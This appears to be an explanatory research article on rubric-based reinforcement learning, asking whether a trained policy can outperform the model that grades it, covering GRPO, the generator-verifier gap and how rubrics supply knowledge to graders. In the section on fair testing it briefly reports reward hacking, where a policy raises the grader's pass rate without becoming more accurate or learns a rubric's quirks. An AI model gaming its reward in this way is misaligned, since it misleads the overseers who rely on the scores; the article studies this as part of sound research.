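# Whether a policy trained on rubric rewards can surpass its grader model

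## What does it mean for a trained model to surpass its grader?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. A second model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and training tries to increase the score based on its judgments. The method extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works well in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked against a known result or a test suite. A question about how to treat a patient rarely has either. It may have several acceptable answers, and a useful score has to reflect safety and completeness as well as accuracy.

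The *policy* is the model being trained. The *grader*, which papers also call the judge or the verifier, is the model that scores it. The *rubric* is the list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one question. Its *author* may be a person or another model, and often consults a *reference answer* when writing it. A reference answer comes from an expert or a stronger model, and the author takes it as good.

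The policy learns only from the grader's marks, so the grader's competence may limit how good the policy can become. Whether it does depends partly on what surpassing a grader means, which is easier to explain after describing the training procedure.

### From criteria to an update

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the grader. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is also risky. The larger GPT-4o turned that reference answer into a rubric, which gives five points for applying the formula, five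 for recommending about 150 over four hours, four for explaining why the first correction should be partial, and fewer for minor matters.

Training then repeats a short loop. The policy writes several answers to the same question (sixteen in these runs), with enough randomness that the answers differ. The grader goes through the rubric and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The weighted share of met criteria is the reward:

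$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. For example, if a rubric has weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

This formula is one of several in use. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which faults have negative weights and an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

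The reward still has to change the policy. The usual tool is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question and gives it an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers that score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 under the invented rubric. The group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens in the best answer and lower the probability of those in the worst. A penalty term keeps the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself.

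Because the mean drops out, only reward differences within a group affect training. A grader that is equally generous to every answer in the group therefore does no harm, as long as the scale has room for the higher scores. If all the answers earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

For the question of a ceiling, it matters more that the grader never shows the policy how to answer and only gives it one number per answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the grader reads the scientific passage behind each rubric while the policy sees only the question. The paper compares this grader to an examiner with an answer key. Training reinforces sentences the policy wrote itself. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) concludes that this limits training, because a reward can only pick from answers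 the policy already produces.

The grader selects among answers the policy writes. If the policy were copying the grader's own answers, it would naturally end up matching the grader, but selection has no such built-in end point. Selection can also compound, because each update changes the distribution the policy draws from, and good answers that used to be rare then appear often enough for the grader to choose among them.

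### Answerer, judge, author

Saying that a policy has surpassed its grader can mean that it has surpassed the grader's answers, the grader's judgement, or the author of the rubric the grader applies.

The policy surpasses the grader *as an answerer* if it answers the same questions better than the grader would without the rubric or reference answer. The comparison excludes these because a grader given either one would mostly copy someone else's solution.

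The policy surpasses the grader *as a judge* if its answers are good in ways the grader cannot detect. An expert would then see a difference in quality between two answers that the grader scores the same.

The policy surpasses the *rubric author* if its answers are better than any the author could have written. This is the most ambitious claim when the author is a physician or a much stronger model.

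A policy can surpass its grader at answering questions without surpassing it at judging answers, as the case of the man with acidosis illustrates. Suppose (this part is invented) that the grader, without the rubric, would recommend the full 780 milliequivalents. The untrained policy does the same in fourteen of its sixteen answers and recommends about 150 in the other two. The grader needs very little medical knowledge to tell these apart, because the rubric states the figure and the grader only has to check for it. The two cautious answers get the high advantages. After enough questions of this kind, the policy routinely recommends partial corrections. If it also does so for new patients, which is far from guaranteed, it now answers better than its grader would. But the grader could recognize every improvement along the way, and the policy may still be well short of the rubric's author,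 who knew the right dose from the start.

Surpassing the grader as a judge is harder because the reward is the same for answers the grader can't tell apart. Suppose a policy writes two physics derivations, one sound and one with an error too subtle for the grader to catch. Both earn full marks, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. The policy may still come to write the sound derivation more often, by luck or because careful habits rewarded elsewhere generalise, but not because of the marks on these two answers.

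If the rubric author makes a mistake, the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, a common test of chat models, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3. A rubric built on that reference would reduce the policy's reward whenever it gave the correct area.

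### The case for a ceiling, and against it

The case for a ceiling is that a grader cannot reward what it cannot recognise, and there is evidence that graders are less reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. Krumdick and colleagues compared the verdicts of model graders with those of human annotators on questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o had an agreement score of 0.46 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. They also expect a weak grader's signal to get worse as the model it grades pulls further ahead. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists this pattern among the known faults of model graders as "capability bias".

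But taken strictly, the argument limits the policy only to what the grader can recognise. It would limit the policy to what the grader can answer if models recognised only the good answers they could have written, but that premise is in dispute. A football coach can see which of two runs was better without being able to outplay the team. Language models may show the same generator–verifier gap, being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The low figure for GPT-4o also doesn't transfer directly to rubric training, where the grader has criteria to work from. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a human-written reference answer, its disadvantage on the questions it had failed disappeared.

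*QUBRIC* (2026) reports training runs with the same questions, rubrics and starting policy but three different graders (a 32-billion-parameter model, a 235-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic's proprietary Sonnet). The resulting policies were of comparable quality. The paper's explanation is that a grader's general capability matters less than how reliably it applies a given rubric and separates better answers from worse ones. This is good evidence that using a smaller grader need not make the policy much worse, but it doesn't show whether any of the policies could answer better than its own grader.

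The football comparison also leaves out a disadvantage graders have. A coach sees the final score and can learn that the advice was bad. During training, a frozen grader has only the rubric and any reference material that came with it, with no later result to check its scores against.

### What a fair test has to measure

To show that a policy surpassed its grader at answering, an experiment needs the grader's score and the policy's scores before and after training, all on a measure that does not depend on the grader. The policy's score before training shows whether it was already ahead, in which case training did not make it surpass the grader. The grader should answer under the same conditions as the policy, with the same room to reason and number of attempts, and without the rubric.

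Two benchmarks recur in this work. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed to it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, but HealthBench still needs a model to apply the physicians' criteria, so its independence depends on which model is used.

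Many papers don't report the grader's own score on the benchmark. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a policy whose grader rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. This comparison shows the benefit of rubrics, but the main text doesn't report how well the grader, GPT-4o-mini, answers the same questions, so readers can't tell whether the policy surpassed it. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench evaluation.

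*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the interesting case because its grader is smaller than its policy. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a grader built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0.335 to 0.388, or about ten more correct answers out of 198. Blind guessing would give 0.25. The improvement is modest, but GPQA-Diamond is scored independently of the grader. The main text again gives no GPQA-Diamond score for the grader's underlying model, which is smaller and may well have scored below the policy even before training. Testing that model on the same 198 questions would take little compute.

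The grader in Xie and colleagues' experiment drew on GPT-4o as well as the small model. Rather than prompting the small model for verdicts, they trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion from the small model's internal activations, so some of GPT-4o's judgement went into the reward. GPT-4o also supplied the final rubric scores, which rose from 0.232 to 0.643, and part of that rise could reflect the policy fitting GPT-4o's preferences. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because in a blind audit members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 of 100 cases.

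The training reward cannot measure whether a policy has surpassed its grader. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that because the rubric supplies the reward during training, its score will rise whether the policy has improved or has merely learned the rubric's quirks. In one extreme case of such reward hacking, from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the grader's pass rate climbed from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

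When an answer key exists, it is the obvious outside measure. Yue and Vance use one for short factual questions, and have a stronger model audit the results for correct answers that don't match the key's wording. For long answers, Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies, none of which was used in training. They also evaluate the medical runs on HealthBench. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but Mahmoud and colleagues rightly don't treat the panel's verdicts as the truth, since three models can share a mistake.

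*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly works around imperfect judges by having the training grader and a stronger model from another family score the same answers every 20 training steps. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all its scores up or down, but it cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so a divergence is informative even if neither judge is quite accurate. This works for tracking one policy over time, but not for comparing the policy with its grader. The two models have different styles, and a judge that scores one style higher will bias the comparison in a way that does not cancel out. An answer key or a panel of blinded experts is safer for that comparison.

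The more ambitious claims need different experiments. To test whether the policy surpasses the grader as a judge, one would collect pairs of the policy's answers where experts agree which is better but the grader does no better than chance, then check whether training had moved the policy toward the better answer in each pair. To test whether the policy surpasses the rubric author, experts would have to compare its answers blind with the author's own, without using the author's rubric, which gives no credit for anything the author didn't think of.

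## Why might a model recognise a good answer that it could not write?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a map shows 20 towns and the roads between some of them, and the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed route takes about 20 look-ups, to confirm that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next and the last town to the first. Finding a route can take far longer. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and although some algorithms avoid trying most of them, no known algorithm is fast on every map.

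The clerk can check the route without knowing how to find it. If grading were always like this, a weak grader could mark the work of a much stronger policy, and the grader's own ability to answer would not limit the policy. Whether this holds in practice depends on how much expert work is easier to check than to produce, as the route is, and on whether language models can do the checking.

### Defining the gap

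Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give a convenient definition of the generator–verifier gap. Let $\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$ be the probability that a single answer from the model is correct. Now let the model write $n$ answers to the same question and select one of them, and let $\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n)$ be the probability that the selected answer is correct. The gap is the difference:

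$$\text{gap}(n) = \text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) - \text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$$

A hypothetical model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time. When it grades its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It writes four answers and picks at random among those it accepts, or among all four if it accepts none.

Each answer has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 chance of being right and accepted, and a 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 chance of being wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is right with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The model rejects all four answers with probability 0.62⁴, or about 0.15, and then picks one at random, which is right only about 10% of the time. The selected answer is right with probability 0.85 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.55, so the gap is 0.25. Writing more answers raises the accuracy towards 0.63 but no further, because the model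 still accepts a fifth of the wrong answers.

The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is also zero if the model never writes a right answer, because then there is none to select, however well the model checks.

A more general definition comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, which allows the generator $f$ and the verifier $g$ to be different models:

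$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Here $J$ is the average quality of a model's answers, and $f[w_g]$ is the generator's output reweighted towards answers the verifier scores higher. In rubric training, the generator $f$ is the policy and the verifier $g$ is the grader.

Much of the research measures the case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model, which is roughly the position of a policy that has just learned to answer as well as its grader. If the gap is still positive at that point, training against the grader can still improve the policy. If the gap is zero, training stalls near the grader's own level. The match is rough because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and a grader may catch errors that it would not make itself.

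### A verifier that cannot generate

One might suspect that recognising and writing good answers can't come far apart in a language model, because the same network does both. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that they can, and they do so for a kind of grader in which the two abilities look inseparable. An *implicit reward model* scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by comparing the probability that the model $\pi$ gives it with the probability that a reference model gives it:

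$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward. Raising an answer's reward here means raising the probability that the model writes it, so learning to reward right answers looks the same as learning to write them.

Razin and colleagues call such a model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Their theorem is that a model can meet this standard even though its total probability of writing a correct answer obeys

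$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The proof is by construction. A simple version multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect answers unchanged, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rescaling shifts every reward by the same amount, so the rewards of correct answers are still exactly $\delta$ higher than those of incorrect ones. The total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta/\beta$ is 2. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion tries, the new model finds one about seven times in a billion. It is still useless for producing answers, but it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

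The paper also defines an *efficient generator* as a model whose chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than polynomially as the prompt gets longer, so the number of tries needed stays manageable. The theorem implies that if the reference model is not an efficient generator, the new model can be a perfect verifier without becoming an efficient generator.

This shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small model with a billion parameters, on prompts that each described a network of points. Each prompt came with two orderings of the points, only one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the trained model ranked the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to write cycles itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

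The result carries over to rubric graders only in part. The model learned to verify from labelled pairs, with the correct cycles supplied by someone else, whereas a grader working from a prompt alone has had no such training on the question it is grading. The model's gap, as defined above, would also be zero, because it verifies answers well but never writes a cycle to select. If it graded answers only as right or wrong, a policy starting from the same weights would get the same mark for every answer and learn nothing, but a stronger policy that occasionally found a cycle could learn a great deal from the same grader.

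### Larger models, harder checks

Song and colleagues measured the gap across several families of models, all now a few generations old. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all the answers.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, got no benefit from checking their own answers, or did worse, under nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Yet both could solve a fair number of the problems. Larger models usually improved when they checked their answers. With the steadier checking methods, the improvement as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose with pre-training compute.

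The measured gap depends on the grading prompt as well as the model. In one comparison, three ways of asking the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 for a verdict each gave a gap of between 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7. A better prompt might therefore reveal a larger gap.

A model can fail to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle, as with sudoku. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its own answers added 17 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. For the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer, selection added essentially nothing. They suspect that most models saw many examples of mathematics being checked during pre-training but very few of sudoku, and that the smaller models could not work out the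 procedure for themselves. They note that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, since a better generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. They note that a positive gap is not assured when a smaller model checks a larger one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly reports that verification is affected by the problem's difficulty and the generator's strength, as well as the verifier's own ability to solve the problem. This makes it harder to train a policy past a fixed grader, because the grader's advantage shrinks as the policy improves.

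### When checking needs the same knowledge as answering

To spot the mistake in "the capital of Australia is Sydney", a reader has to know that the capital is Canberra, or at least that it isn't Sydney. Bare factual claims can't be checked by anything like tracing the route on the map, and much expert knowledge consists of such claims. A grader that reads only a recommended dose of 150 or 780 milliequivalents for the man with acidosis can't tell from the number which is safer. It can check the arithmetic, but that would lead it towards the wrong answer.

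Song and colleagues expected the gap to disappear on questions like these, and it did on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. The accuracy of the Qwen-2 models rose from 14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion, but selection never added as much as one percentage point and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish the gap between recognising and recalling a fact from the computational gap in puzzles and proofs, and from an aesthetic gap, as when someone recognises great prose but cannot write it. To study the factual gap, they taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Throughout training they tested whether each model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the true cure and reject a false one. The models consistently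 learned to verify a fact before they could recall it. With too little exposure to a fact they could do neither, and with enough they could usually do both.

The same pattern appeared in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. These rates imply that, given one true and one false score for the same game, the model accepts only the true one in 70% of cases, only the false one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

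So a model can recognise facts that it can't reliably recall, provided it has seen them often enough. Song and colleagues may have found no such advantage partly because they had each model judge its own mistakes, which are presumably the ones it finds most plausible. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves and did not test whether a model could select among its own answers. A policy and a grader that learned from similar data are likely to share misconceptions, so for them the result from Song and colleagues may be the safer guide.

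Facts that change are a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer in place of the old one, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted both. The new training sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was now wrong. A medical grader with this fault would credit both the current treatment and the one a revised guideline had replaced.

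### Grading questions in finance and law

Expert questions usually mix facts with reasoning, so results on trivia and puzzles can't show how large the gap is for expert questions. Krumdick and colleagues tested this directly when they compared model graders with human annotators, because they knew which questions each grader could answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with full reference answers, and spent about an hour on each. A typical one asks how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The other 40 were the MT-Bench questions, with corrected reference answers.

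Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three expert annotators judged each answer and counted it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases where the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers, each by majority vote over five attempts. Cohen's kappa measures how well each grader agreed with the experts, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision and cover answers graded one at a time.

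| Grader | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, own answer as reference | Questions it failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

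Without a reference, the graders were close to chance on questions they had failed. Yi was a poor grader both on questions it had failed and on questions it had answered correctly, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

The last column shows the same questions and answers graded with a human-written reference. The reference helped every grader, not only GPT-4o, and raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81. This is evidence that the failed questions were not simply harder to grade. The graders had mostly lacked knowledge of the right answer, which a rubric can also supply if it states that answer.

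When GPT-4o had to choose between one right and one wrong answer, its agreement was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had failed. So it could still recognise some good answers that it had not managed to write. Phi-4 could not, as its agreement on the questions it had failed was −0.08. Rubric graders usually score answers one at a time, so the table is the closer comparison, and there the graders showed very little ability on questions they had failed.

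All five graders date from 2024. A stronger model would fail fewer of these questions, but the experiment can't show whether it would be better at grading the ones it still failed.

Evidence from law supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This fits the view that a model grades poorly when it knows too little about the subject, but the grader may also have misjudged answers to questions it could answer itself, because its idea of a good legal argument differed from the examiners'.

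### What a positive gap promises

Song and colleagues show that if a policy learns to imitate the selected answers with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, one round of training improves it by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Any positive gap therefore makes improvement possible if the imitation is accurate enough. The guarantee covers only that round, because training changes the policy and therefore the gap.

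Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of training. They let $U_s$ stand for the model's uncertainty about a single answer and $U_v$ for its uncertainty about the answer it selects, so lower values are better. The gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, and it drives both quantities down:

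$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives learning, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so single answers improve faster than selected ones. The gap then shrinks exponentially from its initial value $G_0$ to a limit $G_\infty$, and the total improvement in single answers is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

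If selected answers do not improve ($\beta = 0$), single answers improve by exactly the amount the gap shrinks. If selected answers improve half as fast as single ones, single answers improve by twice the amount the gap shrinks, because selected answers are getting better too. The initial gap alone is therefore not enough to predict how much a model will gain, since the gain also depends on how fast both kinds of answer improve, which can only be learned by training the model.

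The equations account for more than 90% of the variation in the runs shown for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. That model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 30% to 45%, although these were the problems it trained on. The larger weakness is that the equations describe confidence, and a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how much of the possible gain a model's own checking can deliver. They used puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people, once with each model's own verdicts and once with an answer key, and tested them on puzzles with two to eight people.

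With its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 40.7%, about three-fifths of the gain it made with the key, which took it to 46.6%. The 12-billion-parameter model achieved a similar share, going from 47.5% to 51.1%, against 53.6% with the key. It reached 52.8% when it could also revise the answers it had rejected. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and three of the four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried for accepting an answer made it worse. These are the best results across thresholds, so they slightly overstate the benefit of self-checking.

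The gains were much smaller when the training problems were more open-ended, including proofs and science questions. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on a standard mathematics test. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell plausible but flawed solutions from sound ones, though they could not rule out other causes. They also found that self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but left the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts largely unchanged, which means the models had become more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

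Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of answering, checking and retraining, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models kept discarding rare but correct ones. Training past that point can do harm. In one run by Shafayat and colleagues, which rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer, accuracy rose for several hundred steps and then collapsed.

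## How much of the needed knowledge does the rubric supply?

The graders that Krumdick and colleagues tested could barely judge answers to questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, but they did fairly well once they had a correct reference answer. A rubric can give a grader the same kind of help. The usual argument for rubrics, that they break one hard judgement into several easier ones, combines two claims. The first is that small questions are easier than large ones. A grader that can't judge how good a treatment plan is may still be able to check whether the plan includes a dose. The second is that the rubric supplies facts the grader may not know, such as what the dose should be.

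The policy's limit depends on how the rubric helps the grader. If breaking the judgment into small questions is enough, a grader could write its own criteria and become a better judge without outside help. If the rubric helps mainly by supplying facts, a weak grader can be good enough, but only because the person or model that wrote the rubric knew the answer, and the policy's limit then depends on that author.

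### The bicarbonate rubric, line by line

Gunjal and colleagues print the whole rubric for the man with severe acidosis. The table shortens its criteria and adds what each one requires of the grader.

| Criterion | Weight | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 | Read |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH and other values accurately | 3 | Read, and compare with the question |
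| Mentions that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis | 2 | Read |
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | Check a calculation |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before adjusting the dose | 3 | Check a calculation |
| Explains that the first correction is partial, to avoid the complications of correcting too fast | 4 | Use some medical judgement |
| Fault: gives the full dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | −1 | Use some medical judgement |

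Of the 22 positive points, the grader can award ten just by reading the answer. Another eight require arithmetic, but the rubric supplies both the formula and the result. The other four require some medical knowledge. An answer might justify the smaller dose by saying that too much bicarbonate can make the blood too alkaline, which is a real risk, or by inventing an allergic reaction. The rubric only mentions "complications", so the grader has to know which explanation is sound.

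The hardest medical decision in this case is to give 150 milliequivalents instead of 780, and the rubric already includes that answer. This is by design, as Gunjal and colleagues prompted the rubric author to write criteria that a non-expert can apply without inferring anything or looking anything up.

### Smaller questions without new facts

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a test of the first claim, because it kept the criteria the same and changed only how many the grader considered at once. Three of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded nine sets of answers that people had already judged, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in a single pass. The paper mainly compared these models with two cheaper classifiers, which always read the whole rubric at once, and its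 conclusions were the same in both modes. In either mode, each classifier was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most six of 27 comparisons. If judging one criterion at a time helped a lot, the language models should have pulled clearly ahead in that mode. This fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that a single rating based on the whole rubric trained the best policies. A much smaller grader might still lose track of a long list of criteria.

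A rubric can also have separate criteria without containing any facts about the question. Gunjal and colleagues had the grader check every answer separately for correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. Policies trained with these four fixed criteria did worse than those trained with rubrics written for each question.

A grader that writes its own rubric splits its judgment into smaller questions but gains no outside knowledge, and the results are mixed. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to pick the best of several answers on a standard test of graders. Its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote a rubric and then followed it.

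*C2* (2026) sampled five rubrics per question from the grader's own model and compared the highly rated ones with the poorly rated ones on 300 questions that had both. A Qwen3 model was 61.0% accurate without a rubric and 62.4% accurate with one of its rubrics chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 74.7% with a highly rated rubric and fell to 49.3% with a poorly rated one. The same model wrote all of these rubrics, so the good ones probably drew out knowledge that it had but didn't use when judging directly. But the model doesn't reliably write good rubrics, and on average the harm from poor ones roughly cancels the benefit.

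### The same answers with and without a rubric

Rubrics help more reliably when their author knows something the grader doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 HealthBench questions. They paired each physician-approved answer with a copy that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. They then checked whether graders scored the original higher. Question-specific rubrics made graders of every size more accurate, and the smallest graders improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less.

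This test probably overstates how much rubrics help graders. The rubrics were presumably based on the same physician-approved answers that the graders were supposed to prefer, so each rubric would have described one of the two candidate answers.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by having people write criteria from the instruction, without seeing any answers. Its 1,147 answer pairs are weighted towards cases where the worse answer looks better because it is longer, neater or more confident, so a grader that goes by appearances will score below 50%. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 40.2% of the time without a rubric, 46.7% with a rubric it had written itself and 73.4% with the human one. The much stronger Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5% under the same conditions. The weaker model with a human rubric was therefore a better judge than the stronger model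 with its own. With only two human criteria, picked at random, GPT-4o-mini still scored 64.5%.

The grader still matters. With human rubrics, the six stronger graders all scored between 82% and 86%, about ten points above GPT-4o-mini. Some of the remaining errors came from graders that identified an answer's failure on a required criterion but chose it anyway because they rated its explanation highly.

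The human rubrics in this test often supplied priorities more than facts. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards a correct calculation, even one based on an invented rate of 3%. Presumably, none of these graders needed a rubric to supply the fact that savings depend on interest, but the model's rubric failed to put asking for the rate ahead of calculating. People also chose the better answer in each pair, so part of the improvement may come from graders adopting human preferences rather than finding more errors.

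For expert work, the most useful comparison comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same models as graders and as writers. Professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting set 80 tasks that call for a report of several pages, and wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task. When grading, the models saw only an answer and one criterion, not the question. *ProfBench* measured their agreement with the experts by macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria and averages the two. A perfect grader gets 100%, and one that always gives the same verdict can't exceed 50%.

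GPT-5 scored 78.3% as a grader, and its reports earned 65.9% of the available points. GPT-4.1-mini was only 2 points behind as a grader, at 76.4%, but 12 points behind as a writer, at 53.7%. The gap was wider for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 74.9% as a grader and 27.6% as a writer, though its reports were unusually short. A model can therefore apply an expert's criteria almost as well as a much better writer can. Some models are too weak to do this. GPT-4.1-nano scored 67.9% as a grader, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.7%.

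GPT-4.1 was only modestly worse at grading criteria about reasoning, which make up 63% of the ProfBench rubrics, than criteria about extracting information. It scored 74.4% on the former and 79.8% on the latter. The difference is likely small because of how the reasoning criteria are worded. For example, one from a finance task requires that the report "states that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments". The grader only has to find that statement, because an expert has already done the reasoning needed to decide that the report should include it.

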